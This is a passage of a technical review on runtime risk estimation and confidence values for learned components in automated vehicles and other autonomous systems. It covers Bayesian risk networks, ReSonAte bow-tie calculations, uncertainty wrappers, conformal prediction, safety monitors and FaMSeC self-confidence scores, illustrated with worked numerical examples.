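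Suppose that one kilometre of motorway in 500 has a lane closure. A lorry with a flashing arrow stands at 90% of closures and on 1% of the kilometres without a closure. When the car detects such a lorry, the probability of a closure rises from 0.002 to 0.15. The car can then slow down before it is close enough to detect any cones. If it relied only on time to collision, it would have no reason to slow down at that point.

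SINADRA networks can include the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the behaviour of other road users, all of which an earlier Fraunhofer method left out. They output a risk class for each manoeuvre the car might make. But engineers have to fill in all the probability tables from data or expert judgement. Schneider and colleagues cite a proof of concept and an application to logistics vehicles, but give no figures on how accurate the risk classes are.

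### ReSonAte and the bow-tie diagram

Many safety engineers already draw bow-tie diagrams. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt, 2021) calculates current risk from a bow-tie diagram whose probabilities change with conditions.

A bow-tie diagram has at its center the top event, the moment when people or machines lose control of a hazard. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and the consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers are placed between the threats and the top event, and recovery barriers between the top event and the consequences. In the cones example, the threat is a closure in the car's lane, and the prevention barrier is the learned detector. The top event is the car travelling at speed in the closed lane. The recovery barrier is a radar-based emergency brake, and the consequence is a collision.

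Engineers traditionally use the diagram as a picture, or give each barrier one fixed probability of success. In ReSonAte, that probability is a function of the current state s, which consists of the faults present, the surroundings, and the outputs of monitors such as anomaly detectors. With one threat and two barriers, the risk equation is:

R(collision | s) = R(closure | s) × [1 − P(detector succeeds | s)] × [1 − P(brake succeeds | s)]

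R is the expected number of events in a given period. If there are several threats, the system adds up their contributions to the top event, then multiplies the total by the failure rate of the recovery barrier.

For example, a prototype car might have a much worse detector than the one in the risk register and drive where roadworks are common. At 100 km/h it meets 0.2 closures an hour. In clear weather the detector misses 4% of them, and the emergency brake fails to prevent a collision after one in ten of those misses. In night rain the detector misses 30% of closures.

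| Conditions | Closures met per hour | Share missed | Recovery failures | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, 100 km/h | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| Night rain, 100 km/h | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Night rain, 60 km/h | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.00072 |

Night rain makes the risk 7.5 times as high. If the company's limit is 0.001 collisions an hour, the car can drive normally in clear weather but has to reduce the risk when it rains at night. It could leave the motorway, take a route with fewer roadworks, or slow down, as in the last row. At 60 km/h the car needs about 35 m to stop on a wet road instead of 96 m, so the emergency brake prevents many more collisions. Waymo's June 2026 software similarly slows the car in a possible construction zone.

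The comparison depends on whether risk is measured per hour or per kilometre. At 60 km/h the car also meets fewer closures an hour because it covers less road. Per million kilometres, it would have 12 collisions in night rain at 60 km/h and 8 in clear weather at 100 km/h, so a limit per kilometre might require it to slow down further in night rain. The equation leaves out the danger that a lorry hits the slow car from behind, which needs its own bow-tie diagram.

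### Where the probabilities come from

Hartsell and colleagues estimate how well a barrier works by simulating one threat at a time. If a closure is the only danger in the simulation, every top event is a failure of the detector. They count the n simulations in which a condition held, such as darkness, and the k of those that ended in the top event, and apply Laplace's rule of succession:

P(barrier succeeds | condition) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

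Ten closures with no misses give 0.92 instead of 1, so a short run of good luck doesn't produce a claim of perfection.

Testing every combination of conditions would take too many simulations, since even six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each condition separately and combine the results. In the simplest case, where the conditions are independent, they multiply the success rates for the m current conditions and divide by the overall success rate raised to the power m − 1. If the detector finds 90% of closures overall, 80% at night and 80% in rain, the estimate for a rainy night is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.71. That is a miss rate of 29%, close to the 30% in the table.

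This greatly reduces the amount of data needed, but it can hide a bad combination of conditions. For example, headlight glare on a wet road might make the detector miss half of all closures on rainy nights. The formula would still give a miss rate of 29%, and the engineers would discover the error only if they counted misses on rainy nights separately.

### Tests in simulation

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network used three cameras to steer the car and control its speed, and an emergency brake used radar. The bow-tie diagram had two threats, pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The researchers ran 300 simulations to measure how well the network handled a vehicle in its path. They reused the result for pedestrians because the network handled both about equally well.

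In the simulation, the network's estimated probability of slowing the car in time was only 0.44 even with a clear right-hand camera, and 0.27 with a blurred one. The emergency brake's estimated probability of success was 0.83 in the lightest of five bands of rain, but only 0.042 and 0.056 in the two heaviest. Laplace's rule gives those last two values for no successes in 22 and 16 trials, so the samples were probably small.

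The test used 46 scenes with random cloud, rain and standing water, some with brightened, blurred or partly blocked camera images. The researchers compared the estimated collision rate with the actual collisions over 608 one-minute runs. They also compared ReSonAte with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the true average over all the runs. This was a demanding comparison because no engineer could have known that average in advance.

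ReSonAte still did better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 for the fixed rate. The difference, 30.9, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is about 26 trillion. (Hartsell and colleagues call 30.9 the likelihood ratio itself.) A ratio this large is very strong evidence that the recalculated rate contains information about risk that an average lacks. On average, ReSonAte gave the actual result of a run a probability about 5% higher than the fixed rate did. This gain is modest because chance decides much of what happens in one minute.

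The estimates were less accurate as absolute numbers. Above one collision a minute they tended to be too high, which is a fairly safe error. At the low end they tended to be too low. For estimates up to one a minute, the best-fit line is observed = 0.848 × estimated + 0.159, so an estimate of 0.2 collisions a minute corresponds to about 0.33 observed. A car that relied on such an estimate would carry on when it should slow down.

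Real cars collide far less often than the simulated car in this test, which had about 50 collisions an hour, some 60,000 times the prototype's rate in clear weather. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulations will rarely produce a collision for a more refined system, and suggest deliberately searching for dangerous combinations. The same simulator produced both the probabilities and the test, so the test can't show whether the probabilities would hold on a road.

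The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 5 m in the added time. The researchers also smoothed the risk estimate over 20 values. At one value per cycle, a sudden change takes more than four seconds to have its full effect on the estimate, and the car travels about 120 m in that time.

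The researchers then applied ReSonAte to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The threat was an obstacle within 30 m, and the top event was an obstacle within 5 m. They estimated the probabilities from 350 simulations with obstacles of different sizes and distances and with random thruster failures. In the run they describe, one thruster's efficiency dropped to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 when the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Both changes were in the right direction, but the researchers had not yet compared the estimates with actual collisions.

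### Learned risk indicators and CENTRY

A neural network can also learn to estimate risk directly from sensor data, without a bow-tie diagram. *LADRI* (Patel and Liggesmeyer, 2024) proposes a network that uses distances, speeds, road conditions and pedal positions to rate the severity and controllability of the current situation. It describes two simulated faults, in which a car following another at 60 km/h accelerates without a command and a car on a highway brakes for no reason. The ratings rose as expected. Patel and Liggesmeyer take this as validation but report no accuracy figures. Patel's doctoral thesis, *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), extends the simulated tests to emergency braking and to vehicles that cut in.

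LADRI could detect patterns that no engineer would think to put in a table. But it is also a learned component, so it has the same weakness as the cone detector in conditions missing from its training data. Patel and Liggesmeyer accept that neural networks' predictions come without explanations, which makes it harder to find out why a rating was wrong.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) aims to find the source of a risk as well as its size, for AI systems in general. It predicts how the monitored AI will behave, compares the prediction with the AI's actual behavior, and estimates how much risk comes from the AI's data, hardware and model. It then adjusts whichever part has exceeded its share of the permitted risk. ReSonAte, by contrast, produces a risk estimate and leaves the response to another part of the system.

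Banerjee and Raju have not tested CENTRY experimentally. Their worked example is a hypothetical assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. CENTRY assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer, but the assistant gives a confident one without a source. The "surprise" is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for checking. It separately rates the data risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, so it disables a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree. The predicted data risk then falls to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose all the underlying values, so the example illustrates the calculation but is not evidence that it works.

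They also prove many theorems, often under demanding assumptions. One puts an upper limit on the average time CENTRY would take to detect a lasting rise in risk, but it assumes that CENTRY's model has the correct new value from the moment of the change, which is what a monitor is supposed to determine. Another shows that CENTRY can trace a risk to its source if problems with data, hardware and models affect behaviour in distinguishable ways. That may not hold in the cone example, because a detector that never trained on wet cones and a detector behind a dirty lens could miss the same closures.

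### Assuring the risk model

A risk model is another component that can be wrong. If the car drives faster because its risk model estimates a low risk, people's safety depends partly on that model, and somebody has to show that it is good enough.

The model can leave out a hazard. The bow-tie diagram for the cones omits the planning software's errors, as the risk register's figure did, so they stay out of the risk estimate even though it is recalculated five times a second. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses Bayesian networks to assess risk, no known approach can be said to find every hazard.

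ReSonAte also multiplies the failure rates of the barriers, which is correct only if they fail independently in a given state. Suppose thick spray causes half the missed closures in night rain and also blinds the radar. The brake then fails after 55% of misses instead of 10%, and the prototype has 0.033 collisions an hour, more than five times the calculated 0.006. Engineers who measured the brake on its own would not notice this dependence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns of the same inaccuracy in simplified Bayesian networks.

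Recalculation can remove a safety margin when it is needed if the inputs are wrong. Hartsell and colleagues assume that the system knows the weather. If a faulty rain sensor indicates clear weather on a wet night, the system calculates a risk of 0.0008 and the car stays at 100 km/h. A car designed for the worst case would already have been going slowly.

Schneider and colleagues reply that the risk model should be an extra layer on top of simpler protection. The last layer, such as a conventional emergency brake, must still be present and ensure safety. Ideally, the outer layers work so well that the car rarely needs it. They also argue that engineers can use ordinary methods to assure the capability step, since a ConSert is little more than a set of yes-or-no conditions. They say it is an open question whether safety measures for AI-based models that estimate the risk of a situation can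 be as effective as those for conventional software.

Layers work well when the risk model can only make the car more careful, because a car that wrongly gets a low risk estimate is then no worse off than it would be without the model. But Schneider and colleagues also want the model to let a car continue where it would otherwise have stopped, or follow at 35 m instead of 69 m. If the model is wrong about the wet road, the simple layer has to cope with a 35 m gap, which it can do only if its designers allowed for that. What the last layer can handle without the model therefore limits how much performance a company can safely gain.

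ReSonAte's equations can handle uncertain inputs by averaging the risk over several possible states, weighted by their probability. If the car's estimate is a 90% chance of clear weather and a 10% chance of night rain, the risk is 0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.0013 an hour. That is over the limit of 0.001, so the car slows down until it has better information. This works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. Hartsell and colleagues list confidence bounds on the risk estimate as future work.

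Supporters of runtime recalculation can fairly add that a fixed risk score is also a model, with the same missing branches and often less accurate numbers. ReSonAte beat the best possible fixed rate in simulation. But a mistake in a runtime model immediately changes how the car drives, whereas a mistake in a risk register has no effect until somebody acts on it.

A company could check much of the model without waiting for collisions. The model predicts that the prototype will enter a closed lane at speed about once every 125 hours of driving in clear weather and about once every 17 hours in night rain. Within weeks, the company could compare those predictions with records from a test fleet with safety drivers. Until the predictions have proved accurate in each condition, the car should use the model only to slow down.

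## Confidence values for single outputs

ReSonAte assigns one miss rate to all closures in night rain, although the car may detect one easily and almost certainly miss another. Some engineers therefore want every output of a learned component to come with its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A detector that makes one error in 100 outputs may be too unreliable for a motorway. But if 90% of its errors are among the 5% of outputs rated most likely to be wrong, and the car doesn't rely on those, the error rate among the rest is about one in 1,000.

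The confidence estimate has to refer to a particular mistake. A detector that misses a cone outputs nothing at that spot, so there is no output to attach a value to. For the cones, the useful output is "the lane is clear", and the mistake is giving that output when the lane is closed.

### Output scores and calibration

Most networks that sort images into classes already produce something that looks like such an estimate. The last step, called softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into positive scores that add up to 1. For example, raw outputs of 4 for "clear" and 0.5 for "closed" become 0.97 and 0.03.

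Training an image classifier only raises the score of the correct label on the training images, and it can keep raising that score after the network labels them all correctly. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) explains that such scores are mostly not real probabilities and tend to be overconfident. The scores must also add up to 1 for every image, so a network with only the labels "clear" and "closed" divides the total between them even when the image shows an overturned caravan.

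Engineers check calibration by comparing the scores with what turns out to be true on fresh images. For 1,000 outputs of "lane clear", they might find this:

| Score | Outputs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| About 0.80 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| About 0.97 | 700 | 630 | 90% |

A score of 0.97 implies 21 errors in 700 outputs, but there were 70. The engineers could correct this by replacing 0.97 with 0.90. But suppose 600 of the images were taken in daylight, with 576 correct, and 100 at night, with 54 correct. Accuracy is then 96% by day and 54% at night, so the corrected value is far too high for the night images. To do better, the engineers need information besides the score, such as how dark it is.

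Confidence values also need to separate good outputs from bad ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. This detector is right 83.5% of the time, so it could attach 0.835 to every output and be perfectly calibrated, but the car couldn't use that value to decide which outputs to trust. Researchers often use the Brier score because it penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence value and the result, counting a correct output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The two faults can need different remedies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared estimates for 300 runs of a language model on a question-answering benchmark, and labelled data improved their calibration but not their ability to separate good runs from bad ones.

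### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is software wrapped around the learned component to estimate its chance of error. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, where SINADRA also comes from, have developed it since 2019. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes its parts.

A scope check estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions the component was designed for, for example by comparing its GPS position with a map. Quality factors measure things that make the task harder within those conditions, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. An algorithm builds a decision tree from cases where the engineers know whether the detector was right. The tree is a series of questions, such as "Is it dark?" and "Is it raining?", that sorts inputs with similar error rates into final groups, called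 leaves.

The engineers then run a fresh, representative set of cases through the tree and count the errors in each leaf. If a leaf's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in 200 cases is (1 − p)^200. The upper bound at 99% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 1%:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/200) ≈ 0.023

If the true rate were above 2.3%, a clean result would have had less than a 1% chance. A wrapper for the cone detector might end up with these leaves:

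| Leaf | Calibration cases | Errors | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 4,600 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Night, dry | 200 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Night, rain | 200 | 10 | 9.8% |

The detector made no errors in either of the first two leaves, and their bounds differ only because the engineers had more daylight cases. The wrapper's value therefore combines both meanings of confidence by estimating the chance of error and allowing for how little the engineers know. Each bound still has up to a 1% chance of being too low, so in a tree with 100 leaves, one bound may well be too low.

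The scope check adds to the bound. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) counts every input from outside the intended conditions as an error, because engineers can't test representatively there. If there is a 1% chance that the car is out of scope, the 2.3% bound rises to 0.99 × 2.3% + 1% ≈ 3.3%. This is harsh, but it stops a company from claiming reliability in conditions it never tested.

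People can read a decision tree and check whether its questions make sense, which they can't do with a second neural network. But the tree's confidence value jumps at the boundary of a leaf. If the tree asks whether a pedestrian is more than 15 m away, the estimated chance of error can change sharply between 14.9 m and 15.1 m. Gerber and co-authors tried five smoother alternatives on simulated images of pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising on the Brier score, but all five were harder to interpret and took longer to run.

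Leaves also have too little data in the conditions that worry engineers. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a modern object detector on 10,000 street images. They divided the images by weather and time of day, much as a wrapper does, and estimated performance for each situation rather than each output. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in the images overall and the same share on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

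Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate in that fog at 25%, using the same rule of succession as ReSonAte, and class it as a situation that needs more testing or a restriction on use. The restriction seems justified already. A detector that really found half the people would do this badly less than 1% of the time, if the 22 were independent cases. (Some of them may have been standing in the same picture.)

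They also tested what happens when the system misidentifies the situation. When they labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose towards the clear-day figure. Even a few mislabelled results visibly changed the estimate because there were so few genuine fog results. A wrapper with a faulty rain sensor would make the same kind of error.

Jöckel and colleagues built wrappers for small networks that identify cell types in blood samples from 100 healthy donors. The wrapper adds up the values of individual cells to give lower and upper limits on the share of each type, so a doctor can tell how far errors might have shifted the result. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, taking the network's own answer into account improved the Brier score from 0.00311 to 0.00286. Also accounting for how closely cells cluster in the sample improved it only slightly more, to 0.00279.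 The roughly 2.3 million cells in the calibration data came from only 33 people, so the limits could be too optimistic for a patient with unusual blood.

### Ten images of the same sign

A car normally gets many images of an object as it approaches, and combining them should give a better answer. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests how to combine the confidence values as well.

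The study used 1,307 series of photographs of German traffic signs, each taken from an approaching car, and divided them into training, calibration and test sets. It added nine kinds of simulated degradation, including rain, darkness, haze and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on weather records and real street locations. The network classified ten images from each series, and after each image the system took a majority vote of the network's answers so far. Voting reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%, and the error rate of the vote at the tenth image was 3.69%.

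To combine the values, the new wrapper gives its decision tree four facts about the series, including how many of the earlier answers agree with the current vote and how certain those answers were. Multiplying the chances of error would give a figure that is far too low because, as with ReSonAte's barriers, the errors aren't independent. The same dirt on the lens can affect every image. If each of ten images has an 8% chance of error, the product is about one in 100 billion, compared with the measured 3.69%.

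| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single images, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 |
| Majority vote, ordinary wrapper | 0.0498 |
| Majority vote, chances of error multiplied | 0.0490 |
| Majority vote, highest chance of error used | 0.0588 |
| Majority vote, lowest chance of error used | 0.0481 |
| Majority vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 |

The time-series wrapper was clearly the best, and multiplying the probabilities gave the most overconfident values. The network alone was wrong on about 8% of images, but for 65.9% of cases the time-series wrapper could put an upper bound of 0.72% on the chance of error, at 99.9% confidence.

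That bound is probably too low. Each leaf had at least 200 calibration images, but ten of them could come from one approach to one sign, and Groß and colleagues found that errors within such a series are strongly dependent. Two hundred images from 20 approaches are much weaker evidence than images of 200 separate signs. The degradations were also simulated, and every test image was within the intended conditions, so the experiment left out the scope check.

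### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability for one answer. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the method works with any network, even if the network's scores are poor.

Suppose a network labels what is in the lane as "clear", "cones" or "barrier", and the engineers accept that the set will leave out the true label 10% of the time. They take 99 fresh images with known labels and proceed as follows:

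1. For each image, they subtract the network's score for the true label from 1. The result is high when the network is badly wrong.
2. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. The rank comes from (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Say that this result is 0.7.
3. For a new image, the set includes every label for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.7, which means every label with a score of at least 0.3.

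If the network gives "clear" 0.95, the set contains only "clear". If it gives "clear" 0.50, "cones" 0.42 and "barrier" 0.08, the set contains "clear" and "cones", and the car should slow down.

The proof assumes that the new image and the 99 calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new image's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than the usual assumption that cases are independent and come from the same distribution. Exchangeability still fails if the road no longer resembles the calibration images.

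The guarantee holds on average over all images. If nine closures in ten are in daylight, sets that always include the true label by day and never include it at night meet the 90% target. In general, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible input. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night to get a guarantee for each, but they need enough images of both. They should also check the sets that contain only "clear", because the car keeps its speed in those cases. The average doesn't guarantee that 90% of those sets are right.

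The 90% rate is also an average over the sets of calibration images that the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 images, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 86%. With 1,000 images, it is typically between 88% and 92%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single predictor that engineers have. This is more useful than an average to a company that will install one calibrated detector across its fleet.

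An error rate of 10% is far too high for closed lanes. If the engineers permit only one error in 1,000, they need at least 999 calibration images. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of results, so the only set that meets the guarantee contains every label.

### Unfamiliar and degraded inputs

Wrappers and conformal sets depend on calibration cases that resemble the new input. A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks for this resemblance, usually by computing a score for each input and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such detectors. The oldest for neural networks, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, flags an input if its highest softmax score is low.

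Liu and co-authors use an energy score, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs. It keeps information that softmax discards, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw outputs. For example, raw outputs of 10, 0 and 0 produce the same softmax scores as 2, −8 and −8, with the winning label above 0.999 in both cases, but the energy is about −10 in the first case and −2 in the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce lower energies, so the second input is more likely to be unfamiliar.

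An input's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. The network may correctly detect a cone in a new colour, yet miss a familiar one on an ordinary wet night. Vardal and colleagues, at the universities of York and Oxford, cite work showing that a good detector of unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily a good safety monitor. They instead train a second network to detect when conditions make the first one unreliable.

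Their example is a classifier for speed signs with an accuracy of 98% on clear images. They added haze and blur to 4,110 test images, each at five levels from none to severe, which produced 25 versions of the set, or 102,750 images. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and labelled every image in that version according to the result. They labelled the 15 versions with an accuracy of at least 70% as suitable for normal driving. Seven versions were between 40% and 70%, where the car would have to limit its speed, and three were below 40%, where it would have to stop or hand over to a person. The second network learned to predict the label from the image alone and was right 92% of the time.

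Always answering "normal" would have been right 60% of the time, so the monitor did learn to recognise haze and blur. But the test was easy, because the test images had the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training images, and the random split put different versions of the same photograph in both sets. The haze and blur were also uniform across each image, unlike spray from a lorry.

The monitor predicts how well the classifier performs in the current conditions, not whether a particular output is wrong. Even in conditions labelled "normal", the classifier could misread three signs in ten. The 70% and 40% limits were only examples, and a real car would need much stricter ones.

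### From a value to an action

The car might use the leaves of the cone wrapper to decide how to act on the output "lane clear". In dry daylight, with a bound of 0.1%, it accepts the output and continues. On a dry night, with a bound of 2.3%, it slows down, which also gives it time to collect more images of the same stretch of road. In night rain, with a bound of 9.8%, it checks the laser scanner and continues slowly only if that also shows a clear lane. If the scope check fails, it stops at a safe place, using a fallback that doesn't depend on the detector.

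*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) works out what benefit such rules could bring. In its example, one lorry follows another, and a learned component estimates how much grip the road gives the front lorry. The dangerous mistake is an estimate that is too low, because the front lorry can then brake harder than the follower expects. The simplest rule accepts the estimate if the chance of this mistake is below a threshold, and otherwise assumes the best possible grip. A more flexible rule takes the whole range of possible values from the component and picks the lowest one with an acceptable chance of being too low.

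In the simulation, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a follower that always assumed the best grip needed an average gap of 14.7 m. The simple rule reduced it to 12.6 m and the flexible rule to 10.6 m. Varying the threshold with the situation reduced these gaps by another 0.3 m. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, which is closer to a human's, the best rule reduced the gap by only 13%, from 33.4 m to 29.0 m.

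These gains depend on assumed error distributions and on very good confidence values. The thresholds were one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise. The best bound in the traffic-sign experiment, 0.72%, is 7,200 times the stricter threshold. To support one in a million at 99% confidence, a leaf would need about 4.6 million error-free calibration cases. Current confidence values are good enough for deciding when a car should be careful, but far from good enough to justify a shorter gap on their own.

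### Missed warnings and false alarms

Wherever the engineers set a threshold, some wrong outputs will fall below it and some correct ones above it. Suppose that 10,000 "lane clear" outputs include 100 that are wrong:

| Warn if the chance of error is above | Wrong outputs flagged | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 3% | 70 | 30 | 600 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 2,500 |

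Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% prevents 50 missed warnings but causes 2,400 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. Total harm is lowest at a threshold of 3% if a missed warning is 50 times as bad, and at 1% if it is 500 times as bad.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* states the general principle that a system should intervene when the expected benefit outweighs the disadvantages, whatever the level of uncertainty. If an error would do fifty times as much harm as slowing down, and slowing down would prevent that harm, the car should slow down whenever the chance of error is above 2%. At walking pace, an error would do less harm, so the threshold can be higher. Groß, Adler and co-authors point out that ISO 26262 limits this approach by forbidding engineers to divide driving into situations so narrow that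 each seems to need less protection than driving as a whole.

False alarms can also make a car less safe. At ten outputs a second, the 3% threshold in the table produces 600 false alarms in about 17 minutes. A car that braked for each one would endanger the traffic behind it, and Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore such a monitor or switch it off. They suggest waiting for several high-risk inputs before giving a warning. Waiting for three images in a row instead of one takes another 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 6 m. The wait removes many isolated false alarms, but it doesn't help with missed warnings, because a detector that is confidently wrong about one image of a closure is likely to be confidently wrong about the next two.

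## Confidence values for whole tasks

Before sending a driverless car 200 km through night-time roadworks, a dispatcher has to decide whether it can make the trip. A confidence value for "lane clear" covers only one stretch of road at one moment, so it isn't enough to decide this. Multiplying the values for all the steps doesn't give the probability of completing the trip, because errors aren't independent, as the traffic-sign experiment showed, and the car may recover from some of them. The car can also fail even if every output is correct, for example because the only open route is too slow.

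Some researchers want a machine to produce a confidence value for a whole task before anyone assigns it the task. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) argue that judging whether a complex machine is up to a task is so burdensome that people should delegate that judgment to the machine too. They call the machine's judgment of its own ability machine self-confidence. It accounts for uncertainty about the world, the machine's own condition, and how well the machine can plan and carry out the task.

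Engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder did most of the work of developing this idea into a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account.

### The delivery truck and the dispatcher's standard

Their main example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal them. A dispatcher approves or cancels each run. (The 2018 paper used the same problem with a convoy protecting a VIP.)

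The truck's planning software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- The states are the possible combinations of the truck's position and the gang's.
- The actions are to go straight on, turn left, turn right, go back or wait.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. They depend only on the current state, however the truck got there, which is what "Markov" means.
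- The rewards are points: −100 for each time step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck, and +1,000 for arriving.

A policy specifies an action for every state. The software searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones.

The expected total is a poor guide for the dispatcher. It is an average, so it hides how bad the worst runs are. The points are also partly arbitrary, since multiplying them all by ten would change the total but not how the truck drives. FaMSeC therefore adds a competency standard, which is the minimum result that the person evaluating the truck will accept. It compares the truck with this standard, or with similar benchmarks, on five factors:

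| Factor | What it measures | Method available |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results of the plan meet the standard | Yes |
| Solver quality | How good the plan is compared with a better planner's | Yes |
| Model quality | How well the software's predictions match what happens | In part |
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software has the task the user meant | No |
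| Past experience | How similar tasks went before | No |

### Working out the outcome factor

The software simulates the delivery many times with its chosen policy and adds up the points for each run. It then calculates two averages over all the runs. U is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero. L is the average shortfall, counting runs above the standard as zero. In its simplest form, the score is:

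outcome score = (U − L) / (U + L)

It goes from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run exceeds the standard.

Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 simulated runs, the truck arrives after 4 steps and earns 1,000 − 400 = 600 points. In 250 runs it arrives after 12 steps and ends with −200 points. In the other 150, the gang catches it after 3 steps, for −1,300 points. If the dispatcher wants the truck to arrive within 10 steps, the standard is 0 points. Then U = 0.6 × 600 = 360, L = 0.25 × 200 + 0.15 × 1,300 = 245, and the score is (360 − 245) / (360 + 245) = 0.19.

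Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, turn such scores into words for the operator, with "fair" covering −0.25 to 0.25, "good" the range up to 0.75 and "bad" the range down to −0.75. On that scale, the same 1,000 runs can earn three different labels:

| Standard | U | L | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
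| Arrive within 12 steps | 480 | 165 | 0.49 | Good |
| Arrive within 10 steps | 360 | 245 | 0.19 | Fair |
| Arrive within 6 steps | 120 | 405 | −0.54 | Bad |

The main attraction of the method is that the label depends on what the dispatcher needs, even though the truck and the roads are the same in each row.

The score is easy to misread, though, because it isn't the chance of success. The truck meets the 10-step standard in 60% of runs but scores 0.19. The score can also hide rare disasters. A task with a 99% chance of beating the standard by 10 points and a 1% chance of missing it by 495 scores 0.33, the same as a task with an even chance of beating it by 20 or missing it by 10. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest scoring several outcomes separately. For safety, a dispatcher would probably learn more from being told that the truck arrives on time in 60% of simulated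 runs and the gang catches it in 15%.

### Solver quality

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the plan is bad. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck on a road network with several escape routes, where it normally did well. When they stopped the planner before it had finished improving its policy, every simulated run ended below zero and the outcome score fell to −1. A dispatcher who saw only that score could wrongly conclude that the road network was too difficult.

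Solver quality distinguishes between the two explanations. To measure it, FaMSeC compares the truck's planner with a trusted one that gets far more time and memory. The best possible policy would be the ideal reference, but finding it usually takes more computing power than the truck has, or than anyone has. Engineers run the trusted planner in advance on a range of tasks and train a neural network to predict the rewards it would earn on a new task. On the road, the truck compares its own simulated rewards with that prediction. The score runs from 0, if the truck's planner is much worse, to 2, if it is much better, and 1 means that the two do about equally well.

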